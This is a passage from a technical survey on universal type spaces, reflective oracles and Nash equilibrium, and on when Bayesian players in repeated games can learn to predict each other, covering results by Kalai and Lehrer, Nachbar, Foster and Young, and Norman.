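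The universal space can then be smaller than the set of coherent hierarchies. Heifetz and Samet find it by first discarding the hierarchies that have no extension, then those whose extension isn't concentrated on the other players' remaining hierarchies, and so on. Infinitely many rounds may not be enough, but the process eventually stops at the largest set that another round would leave unchanged. Their example uses a highly artificial set of states. In a game with finitely many states of nature, a coherent hierarchy is a type if the player is certain that the others' hierarchies are coherent, certain that the others are certain of this too, and so on at every order.

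### Knowledge has no universal space

A knowledge space specifies what each player knows in each state, without probabilities. Heifetz and Samet's *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* proves that no universal knowledge space exists. The rank of a space measures the complexity of the most complicated description of knowledge in it. A map that preserves knowledge can only go from one space to another of equal or higher rank. Since there are knowledge spaces of arbitrarily high rank, they cannot all be mapped to a single space in this way.

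Unlike probabilistic belief, knowledge at infinite levels isn't always determined by the finite levels. Suppose Bob knows that Ann has sent finitely many emails, but doesn't know, for any n, that she sent at most n. He then knows the infinite disjunction of these statements without knowing any one of them. His ignorance of each limit doesn't determine whether he knows the disjunction, so descriptions of knowledge can contain new information beyond all the finite levels. With probabilities, if he is certain that the number is finite, his probability that it is at most n must approach 1 as n grows, so his beliefs about the finite limits determine his belief about the disjunction. *On the nonexistence of universal information structures* (Meier 2005) extended the negative result from knowledge to non-probabilistic beliefs more generally.

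A universal space does exist if the modeller limits the depth of the players' reasoning. Fukuda (2024), in *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces*, constructs such a space for knowledge, other non-probabilistic beliefs and probabilities. Fukuda (2025), in *The Hierarchical Construction of a Universal Qualitative Belief Space*, builds it from hierarchies that continue past all the finite orders to a level chosen in advance. The earlier proofs still hold because they depend on there being no such limit.

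Even when a universal space exists, it may not contain a type for every belief about its own states. According to *On the completeness of the universal knowledge-belief space* (Pintér, 2013), this happens in models that combine knowledge with probabilities. The purely probabilistic space T is universal and contains a type for every such belief.

### Why the paradox does not rule out the universal space

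T has a type for every probability distribution on S × T. This is consistent with the Brandenburger–Keisler theorem, which shows that a type space cannot have, for every statement in a certain language, a type that considers possible exactly the cases in which the statement is true.

When S is finite and has at least two members, we can see what happens to their troublesome statement D, that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong. We say that a player considers a type possible if the player assigns positive probability to every neighbourhood of that type. The set of types a player considers possible is then closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Conversely, every non-empty closed set of types is the set that some type considers possible.

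The set of Ann's types that satisfy D isn't empty, since Ann can be certain that Bob is certain she is of some other type. If the set were closed, some type of Bob would consider exactly this set possible, and some type of Ann would be certain that Bob was of that type. She would then believe that Bob assumes D, which is impossible. The set therefore isn't closed, and no type of Bob assumes D. Bob can still be certain that D is true, for example by being certain that Ann is of one particular type that satisfies it. The paradox limits what Bob can assume without removing any probability distribution from the universal space.

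### From beliefs to choices

Harsanyi described his method as "only a partial answer", because the new game still needs a solution concept. In the game with two hunters, both equilibria remain when each hunter has a single type and there is no uncertainty about payoffs. The modeller can include choices in what players are uncertain about, so that Ann's type has a belief about what Bob will do. Her best responses then follow from the definition, but a type space contains no procedure for computing them or breaking ties. It also doesn't explain why Bob's types choose as they do. Reflective oracles address part of this gap, since a program can query one about other programs' choices.

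A type space doesn't explain where the beliefs came from either. Harsanyi's lottery is usually a fiction, and in the universal space many combinations of types have no common prior. For example, Ann can be certain that Bob's costs are high while Bob knows that they are low. Mertens and Zamir show that each player can test, from their own type alone, whether everyone's beliefs are consistent with a common prior and, if so, work out that prior. The player is certain of the result, but this certainty rests on their own beliefs, which may be wrong. The existence theorems don't require a type's beliefs to be accurate or based on evidence.

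## Reflective oracles and Nash equilibrium

Type spaces do not specify how players turn their beliefs into choices. The reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues defined in 2015, gives programs a way to do this.

Benya Fallenstein's forum post *Topological truth predicates* (2014) presented an earlier form of the idea, using set theory instead of programs. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano suggested a version for oracle machines. He and Jessica Taylor had worked it out in 2013, after he discussed the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

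### The definition

The oracle receives a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and answers 1 or 0. M may flip coins and may query the oracle itself. Suppose that M is certain to halt and output either 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every such M and every p:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
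- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

M's behaviour can depend on the oracle's answers, so these conditions require the answers to be consistent with one another. Each answer is an independent random draw, even when a program repeats a query.

Let L be a program that queries the oracle about L with p = 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2 for every reflective oracle, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

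The oracle still gives precise information about L. It always answers 1 when p is 0.49 and always answers 0 when p is 0.51. A program that reverses the oracle's answer about itself at 0.49 is a different program from L, and it outputs 1 with probability 0.49.

If M might run forever, the second condition becomes that the oracle must answer 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must then answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5. When p is between 0.3 and 0.5, the oracle can treat the remaining probability of 0.2 as belonging to either output.

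### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof relies on a fixed point among pairs of infinite lists. For every query (M, p), the first list contains a number a(M, p), which will be the probability that the oracle answers 1. For every program M, the second contains a number v(M), which will be the probability that M outputs 1. A program includes the contents of its memory, so M becomes a new program after each step of computation.

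Given any pair of lists, one can produce an updated pair as follows.

1. The new a(M, p) is 1 if v(M) is above p, 0 if v(M) is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
2. The new v(M) depends on the next step of M. If M halts with output 0 or 1, the new v(M) is that output. If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, it is v(N). If M flips a coin, it is the average of the values for the two possible next programs, weighted by the coin's odds. If M queries the oracle, it is a similar average, weighted by the oracle's answer probabilities.

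Suppose a pair of lists is one of its own updates. By induction on the number of steps, v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most the probability that M does not output 0. If M always outputs 0 or 1, these bounds are equal, so v(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. The first rule then makes the oracle reflective.

To find such a pair, Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The set of all pairs is convex and compact. Each pair has at least one update, and its updates form a convex set because the rules either fix an entry or allow a whole interval. The graph is closed because if v(M) is above p in the limit of a sequence, it is above p from some point in the sequence onward. In a comment on Benya Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), Cole Wyeth pointed out that checking sequences is enough only if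 the space has a suitable notion of distance. This space has one because there are only countably many programs and queries.

Random answers are essential to the proof. Without them, a(M, p) would jump from 0 to 1 as v(M) passed p, and there might be no fixed point.

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a stronger result. One can fix the answers to some queries arbitrarily in advance and still find answers to all the others that satisfy the conditions.

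### An agent that makes one query

Suppose an agent has to choose between actions 0 and 1. Its world program W(a) simulates what happens if the agent takes action a and outputs a utility between 0 and 1. If the agent is unsure how the world works, W can begin by drawing a hypothesis at random. W may also contain other agents trying to predict this one, so the agent can't safely compare its actions by simulation.

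Instead, the agent writes a program E without running it. E would run W(1) and W(0) to get utilities u₁ and u₀, and then output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. Overall, E outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore queries the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and takes whichever action the oracle returns. If the actions have equal expected utility, the oracle may answer randomly, but either action is then optimal.

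Suppose the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, and these amounts have utilities of 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

These agents follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the effects it would cause. W(a) replaces the agent's own output with a and leaves the other agents' programs as they are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with action 1 as cooperation and the payoffs divided by 4 so that they lie between 0 and 1, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1/4 whatever the opponent does. E therefore outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and the oracle always answers "defect". In the comments on the 2014 post, Fallenstein confirmed that the agents would defect, but did not recommend this as a desirable feature.

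### Why the agents play a Nash equilibrium

Several such agents can share a world. Agent 1's program E₁ then contains the other agents, who query the oracle about their own programs E₂, E₃ and so on, and those programs contain agent 1. The recursion theorem allows programs to refer to one another this way. The programs don't loop forever, because each agent makes one query and stops.

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 about Eᵢ. The reflective conditions require sᵢ to be 1 if action 1 is strictly better against the other agents' probabilities, and 0 if it is strictly worse. If the actions are equally good, sᵢ can take any value. These are the conditions for a best response, so the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflective conditions for all their queries.

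Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. With two actions per player, we can fix the oracle's answers about E₁, E₂ and so on at the equilibrium probabilities. These answers meet the conditions for a reflective oracle because they form an equilibrium, and the stronger existence theorem then supplies answers to all other queries.

A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomize independently, so the oracle must answer repeated queries independently. Otherwise, the second player in Matching Pennies could make the first player's query, learn the first player's move and choose the opposite.

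Leike and colleagues extend the theorem to games in which players move repeatedly and discount later payoffs. If a program with a reflective oracle can carry out the opponents' strategies, another program with the same oracle can carry out a best response to them. Nachbar and Zame showed that ordinary programs lack this property. Leike and colleagues also prove that programs with a reflective oracle can play a subgame-perfect equilibrium of any such game.

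### A lopsided Matching Pennies

The following version of Matching Pennies shows how the oracle's answers determine the players' probabilities. The first player gets a smaller payoff for matching on tails than on heads, and the two players' payoffs always sum to 1.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Tails | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Let 1 stand for heads. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers "heads" to the first player, and y the probability that it answers "heads" to the second.

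- The first player expects y from heads and (1 − y)/2 from tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3y)/4.
- The second player expects 1 − x from heads and (1 + x)/2 from tails, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability (3 − 3x)/4.

If y is above 1/3, E₁ outputs 1 more than half the time, so x must be 1. But then E₂ never outputs 1, so y must be 0. If y is below 1/3, x must be 0, so E₂ outputs 1 three quarters of the time and y must be 1. Only y = 1/3 is consistent. Then x must also be 1/3, since any other value would require y to be 0 or 1. So both players choose heads with probability 1/3. The first player's expected payoff is 1/3 and the second's is 2/3.

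The 1/3 is the frequency of "heads" answers that leaves the other player indifferent. It is not an estimate of what E₁ and E₂ do, since at these values each outputs 1 exactly half the time.

This bears on the earlier puzzle about Holmes, who had no reason to follow the recommended probabilities. Each agent here acts on a single answer from the oracle instead of choosing probabilities, and consistency determines how often the oracle gives that answer. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic optimal strategy always exists, but that programs with a reflective oracle typically can't compute one. For example, a program can't reliably choose heads whenever there is a tie, because the oracle may answer at random at an exact tie, which keeps the program from reliably detecting it.

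### Building an oracle from a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also construct part of an oracle from the equilibrium of a finite game. They start with a finite list of queries about programs, where each program makes at most B queries, all from the same list. Every query has a main player who chooses 0 or 1. For a query about a program M and a probability p, the main player earns p for choosing 0 and, for choosing 1, has an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. In equilibrium, the main player therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below, as the reflective conditions require. The probability that the main player chooses 1 is then used as the probability that the oracle answers 1.

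Repeated queries complicate the construction. Suppose the oracle answers 1 to some query with probability x, and M makes that query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1. M then outputs 1 with probability x², but using one player's single move for both answers would give probability x. The game therefore gives each main player B copies, which have to randomize independently with the same probability as the main player.

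Each copy plays against an auxiliary player, which forces the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player in equilibrium. The copy earns 1 if it matches the auxiliary player, and the auxiliary player earns 1 if it matches the main player when the copy does not. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best to choose 0. The copy would then also do best to choose 0, which contradicts its choosing 1 more often. The same argument with 0 and 1 swapped shows that the copy cannot choose 1 less often than the main player.

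With n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players. The game for the program L, which reverses the oracle's answer about itself, has only three. The main player earns 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it earns 1 if the copy chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. If both choose 1 with probability x, then choosing 1 has an expected payoff of 1 − x, and the only equilibrium is x = 1/2.

Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers to such a list of queries. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a similar oracle that is computable because it answers only queries about programs that run for a short enough time.

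### Approximating a full reflective oracle

The proof from Kakutani's theorem gives no way to find a full oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program working through a numbered list of all queries can produce guesses that converge to that oracle's answer probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

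1. At stage k, it considers tables that give an answer probability for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It tests a table by running the programs in those queries for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle. It stops a program that makes an unlisted query, and allows for rounding errors. The test can only underestimate how often a program outputs 0 or 1, so a table that fails can't be a rounded version of any reflective oracle.
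3. If a table passes, the program looks for a more precise table at stage k + 1 that is consistent with it and also passes. If there is none, the program goes back and tries a different table.

A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded versions pass every test, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program eventually settles on one, although a table that has passed many tests may still fail a later one. The limit of these settled choices is a reflective oracle.

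No reflective oracle is fully computable. If one were, a program could calculate roughly how likely the oracle was to answer 1 about that program, and then output the less likely answer. Because the program's output would be deterministic, the oracle would have to give that output as its answer with certainty, but the program would output the opposite. L avoids this contradiction because it receives only a single random answer, not the probability behind it.

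The same argument shows that no program can solve the halting problem with a limit-computable reflective oracle. A program that did so could also compute anything limit-computable, including the oracle's answer probabilities, and could then do the opposite of what the oracle predicted. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

Some reflective oracles contain the solution to the halting problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that an oracle's freedom over programs that never halt allows it to encode any information. Each number n can be paired with a different program that runs forever. An oracle may answer 1 about this program if machine n halts and 0 if it doesn't, and some reflective oracle does so for every n. A program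 with that oracle can look up whether a machine halts. The definition doesn't require an oracle to contain this information, and a limit-computable one can't.

### Reflective oracles and type spaces

Type spaces and reflective oracles both give a consistent account of players who reason about one another without end, but they rest on different assumptions and explain different things.

| | Type space | Reflective oracle |
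|---|---|---|
| What the players share | A space of possible types | All of the oracle's answer probabilities |
| Whether beliefs can be wrong | Yes, about anything uncertain | Yes, about which programs are running |
| How players choose | Not specified | By querying the oracle |
| What selects an equilibrium | Nothing, unless the modeller assigns suitable beliefs | The oracle |

In the universal type space, players can disagree about almost everything, as long as they agree that everyone's beliefs are coherent. Players with a reflective oracle must agree even on the oracle's arbitrary choices, such as how it breaks ties.

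In a type space, Ann can be certain that Bob will hunt deer when he will hunt hare. With a reflective oracle, she can't make this mistake if she knows which program Bob is running and that program always halts, because the oracle predicts its behavior correctly. But she may be wrong about which program he is running. Wyeth and colleagues let each player have separate beliefs about the others' strategies. Someone who has often seen an opponent choose rock may reasonably choose paper, even though the equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors is to randomize evenly. The 2014 post therefore predicts Nash equilibrium only for agents with "enough common knowledge".

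An agent with an oracle can find a best response and break any tie with a single query. Its program is short and always halts, but it leaves all the difficult work to the oracle, which no computer can fully reproduce.

The deer hunt shows how the oracle selects an equilibrium. With the payoffs halved to lie between 0 and 1, a hunter does better to hunt deer if the other does so with probability above one half. There are three consistent sets of answers: both hunters hunt deer, both hunt hare, or each hunts deer with probability one half. The reflective conditions don't favour any of the three. When a commenter asked about games with several equilibria, Fallenstein replied that the choice "gets outsourced to the oracle". In a type space, by contrast, the modeller assigns the hunters' beliefs, and if these don't match, the hunters may not play an equilibrium.

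### Whether a shared oracle assumes too much

One can object that a shared oracle assumes the coordination it should explain. Suppose two hunters consult different reflective oracles. They would both hunt deer if they shared the first oracle, and hare if they shared the second. Each oracle is accurate about programs that use it, but neither describes a pair of hunters who use different oracles, so the hunter with the first oracle goes after deer alone and gets nothing.

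The objection is weaker when there is only one equilibrium. In the lopsided Matching Pennies, every reflective oracle answers "heads" with probability 1/3, so the players would be in equilibrium even with different oracles. Players with different oracles would also be in equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

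Fallenstein and colleagues treat the oracle as part of the imagined world's laws of physics, so all agents in that world would share it. This makes the assumption of a shared oracle coherent but doesn't make it realistic. Their main claim, that game theory doesn't need to treat players as special objects, doesn't depend on explaining how players settle on one equilibrium. Classical game theory doesn't generally explain that either.

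Wyeth, Leike, Taylor and colleagues concede that it is "hard to see" how to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, but they offer several partial defences. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about one another has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. A single agent could also sensibly use one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings. More speculatively, members of the same culture, or subagents within one mind, might share something like an oracle.

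The single-agent case is the most convincing, but it involves no coordination between separate players. Two hunters could expect each other to go for deer because they share a culture, such as a village tradition of hunting deer. But then the tradition already explains their coordination, and the oracle adds only a model of how they reason given that tradition.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes an oracle that instead answers questions about a single universal predictor, which forecasts by averaging over all programs that can use the same oracle. The paper proves that such oracles exist. Its model includes worlds whose inhabitants use the predictor themselves, though they still have to share an oracle.

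## When Bayesian players can learn to predict each other

Even players who share a reflective oracle may not know which programs their opponents are running. They then have to learn from each other's moves. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) gives conditions under which this kind of learning leads to equilibrium.

The players repeat the same game forever, discount later payoffs and see every past move. Each player knows their own payoffs and has a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might be using. A strategy in a repeated game specifies a response to every possible history, so the prior also includes beliefs about how the opponent will learn. After each round, the player uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of strategies that made the observed move likely and lower the probability of the others.

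### The 1993 theorem

The argument has four steps.

1. Each player uses a strategy that is a best response to their own prior.
2. Each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is actually using.
3. Each player's forecast of the rest of the game then gets arbitrarily close to the true probabilities.
4. Since the players are responding optimally to almost correct forecasts, play gets close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, for any ε greater than zero.

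The third step works because a grain of truth limits a player's total prediction error. Suppose the player's prior gives the opponent's actual strategy a weight of 0.01. The player then gives every possible history at least one hundredth of its true probability. Bad predictions tend to lower the ratio of the player's probability for the actual history to its true probability, so if they went on forever, the ratio would fall below one hundredth. In a game with two actions, the squared prediction errors add up to at most about 2.3 on average over the whole game, so errors of 0.1 or more can occur in at most about 230 rounds on average.

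The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires that any set of infinite histories with positive probability under actual play also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. Suppose a player is certain that the opponent picks heads with probability 1/2 in every round, but the true probabilities are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The player's prior assigns zero probability to the opponent's actual strategy, but absolute continuity still holds because the true probabilities approach 1/2 fast enough.

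Players learn only about situations that arise, which complicates the fourth step. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may cooperate because they fear permanent retaliation, even though the opponent would forgive a defection. The player never defects and so never discovers the mistake. Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by constructing an equilibrium with almost the same moves, in which the opponent would react as the player fears.

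Kalai and Lehrer (1993) left open whether play must also come to resemble an exact equilibrium. Levy (2015), in *Limits to rational learning*, proved under the same assumptions that it need not. Play can remain "mutually singular" to that of every exact equilibrium, meaning that some set of infinite histories has probability one under actual play and zero under the equilibrium. Infinite sequences of tosses from two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501 are also mutually singular. Ten tosses hardly distinguish the coins, but their long-run frequencies of heads differ with certainty. Levy's result likewise depends on comparing entire infinite histories. Over finite stretches, the players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem do approach an exact equilibrium.

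### A grain of truth in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example in which a grain of truth is easy to obtain. They considered a class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each date, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until that date or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. It also contains a strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Once either player defects, both go on defecting, so a player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. As Leike and colleagues note, the best response to any prior over this class is therefore in the class.

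Suppose a player gives weight 0.01 to "never defects first" and spreads the other 0.99 over the possible dates of the first defection, with half on round 1, a quarter on round 2, an eighth on round 3 and so on. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation rule out the first ten dates and leave a total weight of 0.99/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, on the later ones. The probability of "never defects first" rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 0.91, and the player's probability that the opponent will defect in the next round falls from 0.495 to about 0.04.

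Whether two players with this prior get that far depends on their patience. With the payoffs used earlier, a player does best never to defect first if each round counts for at least 97 per cent as much as the one before, and to defect immediately if it counts for 96 per cent or less. In the first case both players cooperate forever, and in the second both defect forever. Both outcomes are equilibria, and in both cases each player's prior contains a grain of truth.

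The class no longer works if tit-for-tat is added. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it resumes cooperating after the opponent does. Suppose a player's prior assigns probability 0.75 to defecting from round 1, 0.2 to tit-for-tat and 0.05 to all the other strategies together, and each round's payoff counts half as much as the previous round's.

- In round 1, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. It may cost the player some of the opponent's later cooperation, but the expected loss is at most 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.45, so the player should defect.
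- If the opponent cooperated in round 1, the probability of tit-for-tat rises to 0.8. The opponent will defect in round 2 whatever the player does. Cooperating in round 2 costs the player 1, but it wins back a tit-for-tat opponent's cooperation in round 3, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The player should therefore cooperate.

The best response is to defect first and then cooperate, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this. An opponent whose prior covers only that class would therefore assign the best response zero probability. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it considers possible.

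The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains best responses to priors over that class. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution if each player's class contains only their equilibrium strategy, but the players then have nothing to learn.

### Nachbar's theorem

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996, final version 1997) shows why players who are cautious, giving some weight to every strategy an opponent might reasonably use, often still fail to obtain a grain of truth.

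No player can learn to predict every possible strategy. Given any method of prediction, some opponent always picks the move that the method considers less likely, and the predicted probability is then wrong by at least one half in every round. So each player can prepare only for a limited set of opposing strategies. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a more general treatment that appeared in final form in 2005, considers one set of strategies for each player and asks whether the sets and the players' beliefs can meet these conditions:

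- Learnability. If both players use strategies from their sets, their predictions for the next round become accurate in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
- Caution and symmetry. If one player's set includes a pure strategy, which never randomizes, the other's set includes strategies that copy its moves, reverse them or translate them in any other fixed way, at least in nearly all rounds.
- Purity. For every randomizing strategy, the set includes a pure strategy whose moves all have at least some minimum probability under the randomizing one.
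- Consistency. Each player's set includes strategies that are best responses to that player's beliefs, or come arbitrarily close.

Limiting the complexity of strategies usually produces sets that meet the second and third conditions, such as the set of strategies that remember only the last ten rounds or the set that a computer program can carry out.

Nachbar proves that no beliefs satisfy all four conditions if the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does. In many games the result also holds for patient players. It does so whenever no single action guarantees a player as much as they could earn by responding optimally to the opponent's most harmful mixed strategy. In Matching Pennies, a single action guarantees only 0, while the optimal response earns one half on average. Rock-Paper-Scissors,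 the Battle of the Sexes and many coordination games also qualify. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not, and impatient players have no difficulty there because always defecting is best for them whatever they believe.

The proof is another diagonal argument. Take any pure strategy *s* in the first player's set for Matching Pennies. By caution and symmetry, the second player's set includes a strategy that computes the next move of *s* and plays the opposite, which Nachbar calls an "evil twin" of *s*. If the first player used *s* against this opponent, they would lose nearly every round and, by learnability, come to expect this. Tossing a coin would then be better than continuing with *s*, since it would win half the time. But a best response to a player's beliefs has to remain optimal after every history that those beliefs allow, including this one. So *s* is not a best response, even if the actual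 opponent plays a different strategy.

Randomizing doesn't help. If a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every pure strategy it might end up following. By purity, the set contains one of these pure strategies, but we have just seen that no pure strategy in the set is a best response. The 1997 paper left largely open whether players could avoid this problem by both randomizing and settling for approximately best responses, and the 2005 paper shows that they cannot.

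Nachbar compares this problem to Binmore's, in which machines read each other's programs. In Nachbar's problem the players start out ignorant of each other, but if they are certain to learn to predict each other, each strategy must eventually be optimal against every opponent in the set.

### How cautious players can fail to learn

An example from Nachbar's first paper shows what can go wrong. Two players of Matching Pennies each give some probability to only three strategies for the other: always playing heads, always playing tails, and tossing a fair coin every round. The first player, who wants to match, can best respond by making some opening move and then forever repeating the second player's opening move. The second player can likewise keep playing the opposite of the first player's opening move.

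Suppose both players open with heads. From round 2 on, the first player plays heads and the second plays tails, so the second player wins every round. The first player has seen one head followed by only tails. Of the three strategies, only coin tossing could have produced this, so the first player is certain that the opponent is tossing a coin and that no other choice would do better. Whatever the opening moves, one player loses every later round for the same reason.

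Each prior gives coin tossing a positive weight, and the players would be in equilibrium if both tossed coins. But coin tossing is a best response only for a player who gives no weight to the other two strategies, so both players would have to be certain of the equilibrium before they started.

Consistency fails in this example because the players optimize, but their best responses are strategies that neither thought the other might use. Enlarging the sets doesn't help as long as they meet the other conditions, because the best responses become more complicated too. If the sets contain every computable strategy, a prior that gives weight to all of them cannot be computable, because no program can list at least one working program for each computable strategy without also listing some that fail to answer. Nachbar shows that, in the games covered by the theorem, no program can come arbitrarily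 close to a best response to such a prior, although a program could do so against any single computable strategy if payoffs are discounted. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using programs that can consult a reflective oracle.

Nachbar's theorem shows that in many games caution alone can't guarantee that players have beliefs suitable for learning, and that their priors must already exclude some strategies in a way that favours an equilibrium. Players may still happen to have suitable beliefs, so learning need not fail whenever the four conditions conflict. The theorem is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's, which assumes the grain of truth.

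### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no restrictions on priors or learning methods, but drop the assumption that the players know each other's payoffs. In their version of Matching Pennies, the prize depends on how a player wins. For example, the first player gets an ice cream cone for matching on heads and a milkshake for matching on tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes the prizes. In the formal model, a random draw before the first round changes every payoff by a small amount, and the payoffs then stay fixed. As in Harsanyi's lottery, the players all know the odds, but each sees only their own result.

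The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round.

1. Suppose both players predict each other well in some round. They cannot both be certain to make particular moves, because Matching Pennies has no equilibrium of that kind. So at least one of them randomizes.
2. A player who optimizes will randomize only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff, given that player's prediction.
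3. The prediction can depend on past moves and initial beliefs, but not on the opponent's private payoffs. Only finitely many histories are possible before any given round, so the player can have only finitely many predictions in that round.
4. For each of these predictions, the player's payoffs would have to satisfy an exact equation. If the prediction is heads with probability 0.127, for instance, the values of the four outcomes must balance at exactly 0.127. A draw from a continuous range has no chance of doing this.

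So with probability one neither player ever randomizes, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad prediction. Foster and Young credit James Jordan with using a similar argument in 1993 to show that such short-sighted players cannot learn a mixed equilibrium.

Their own contribution is to extend it to players with any degree of patience, who might follow complicated plans that depend on each other's moves. If both players predicted well, their forecasts would be almost correct for long stretches. Because the game is nearly zero-sum, neither could expect to do much better in such a stretch than by tossing a coin. Both would therefore have to keep randomizing, because an opponent could exploit any predictable move. But a player who randomizes throughout a long enough stretch must be exactly indifferent between playing only heads and playing only tails during it, which again has probability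 zero.

The theorem covers any finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, provided the random changes to the payoffs are small enough. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not settle close to an equilibrium. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, at least one player's beliefs in these games must therefore violate absolute continuity.

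Foster and Young also consider normally distributed changes to the payoffs of any finite game. These changes can be arbitrarily large, so they have some chance of turning the game into one like Matching Pennies, where learning fails. That chance may be tiny, so this result is much weaker.

An outside observer may still see a regular pattern. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent's next move will follow the frequencies of their past moves, and responds optimally. In ordinary Matching Pennies, both players' frequencies approach one half. Each player comes to think that the other is tossing a coin, although typically neither randomizes. Equilibrium frequencies in data on repeated play are therefore not evidence that the players can predict each other.

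### Learning only what rational opponents would do

Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that Nachbar requires players to learn too much. Consider a coordination game in which both players earn 2 if the first plays heads and the second tails, 1 if they do the reverse, and nothing if they match. An evil twin of a player who always plays heads is an opponent who also always plays heads, so that both earn nothing forever. An opponent who could predict the other player's heads and cared about their own payoff would switch to tails.

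Norman therefore drops the requirement that players can learn to predict every pair of strategies in their sets. They only need to learn to predict the play that results when both respond almost optimally to their beliefs. Norman proves that this weaker learnability, together with consistency, is enough for play to approach an approximate equilibrium.

The evil twin then matters only if harming the other player is also in its own interest, in which case Norman calls it an "evil genius". For impatient players, the conflict between the conditions persists in games where every action earns a player too little once the opponent makes the reply that is best for them. The threshold is what the player could earn by responding optimally to the opponent's most harmful mixed strategy. In Matching Pennies, the threshold is one half, but the opponent's best reply to any definite move leaves the player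 with 0, so the conflict persists. In the coordination game, the first player's threshold is 2/3. If the first player plays heads, the opponent's best reply is tails, which gives the first player 2, so the conflict disappears.

Norman also gives an example in which fairly unsophisticated beliefs are enough for players to learn to predict each other. The players gain by choosing the same action, and both know that strategies depend on at most a fixed number of past rounds. If that number is large enough and each player starts with a uniform prior over such strategies, these strategies include approximate best responses that lead the players to coordinate and to predict each other. The players must know the limit on memory because, without it, strategies that have looked alike so far could always differ later in new ways.

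This shows that learning is possible in such games, but not that it always happens. Nachbar's three-strategy example also works when both players want to match. Suppose one opens with heads and the other with tails, and each then permanently switches to the other's opening move. They fail to match in every round, and each is certain that the other is tossing a coin. Norman's theorem does not apply because these players consider only a limited set of strategies possible, and their best responses lie outside that set.

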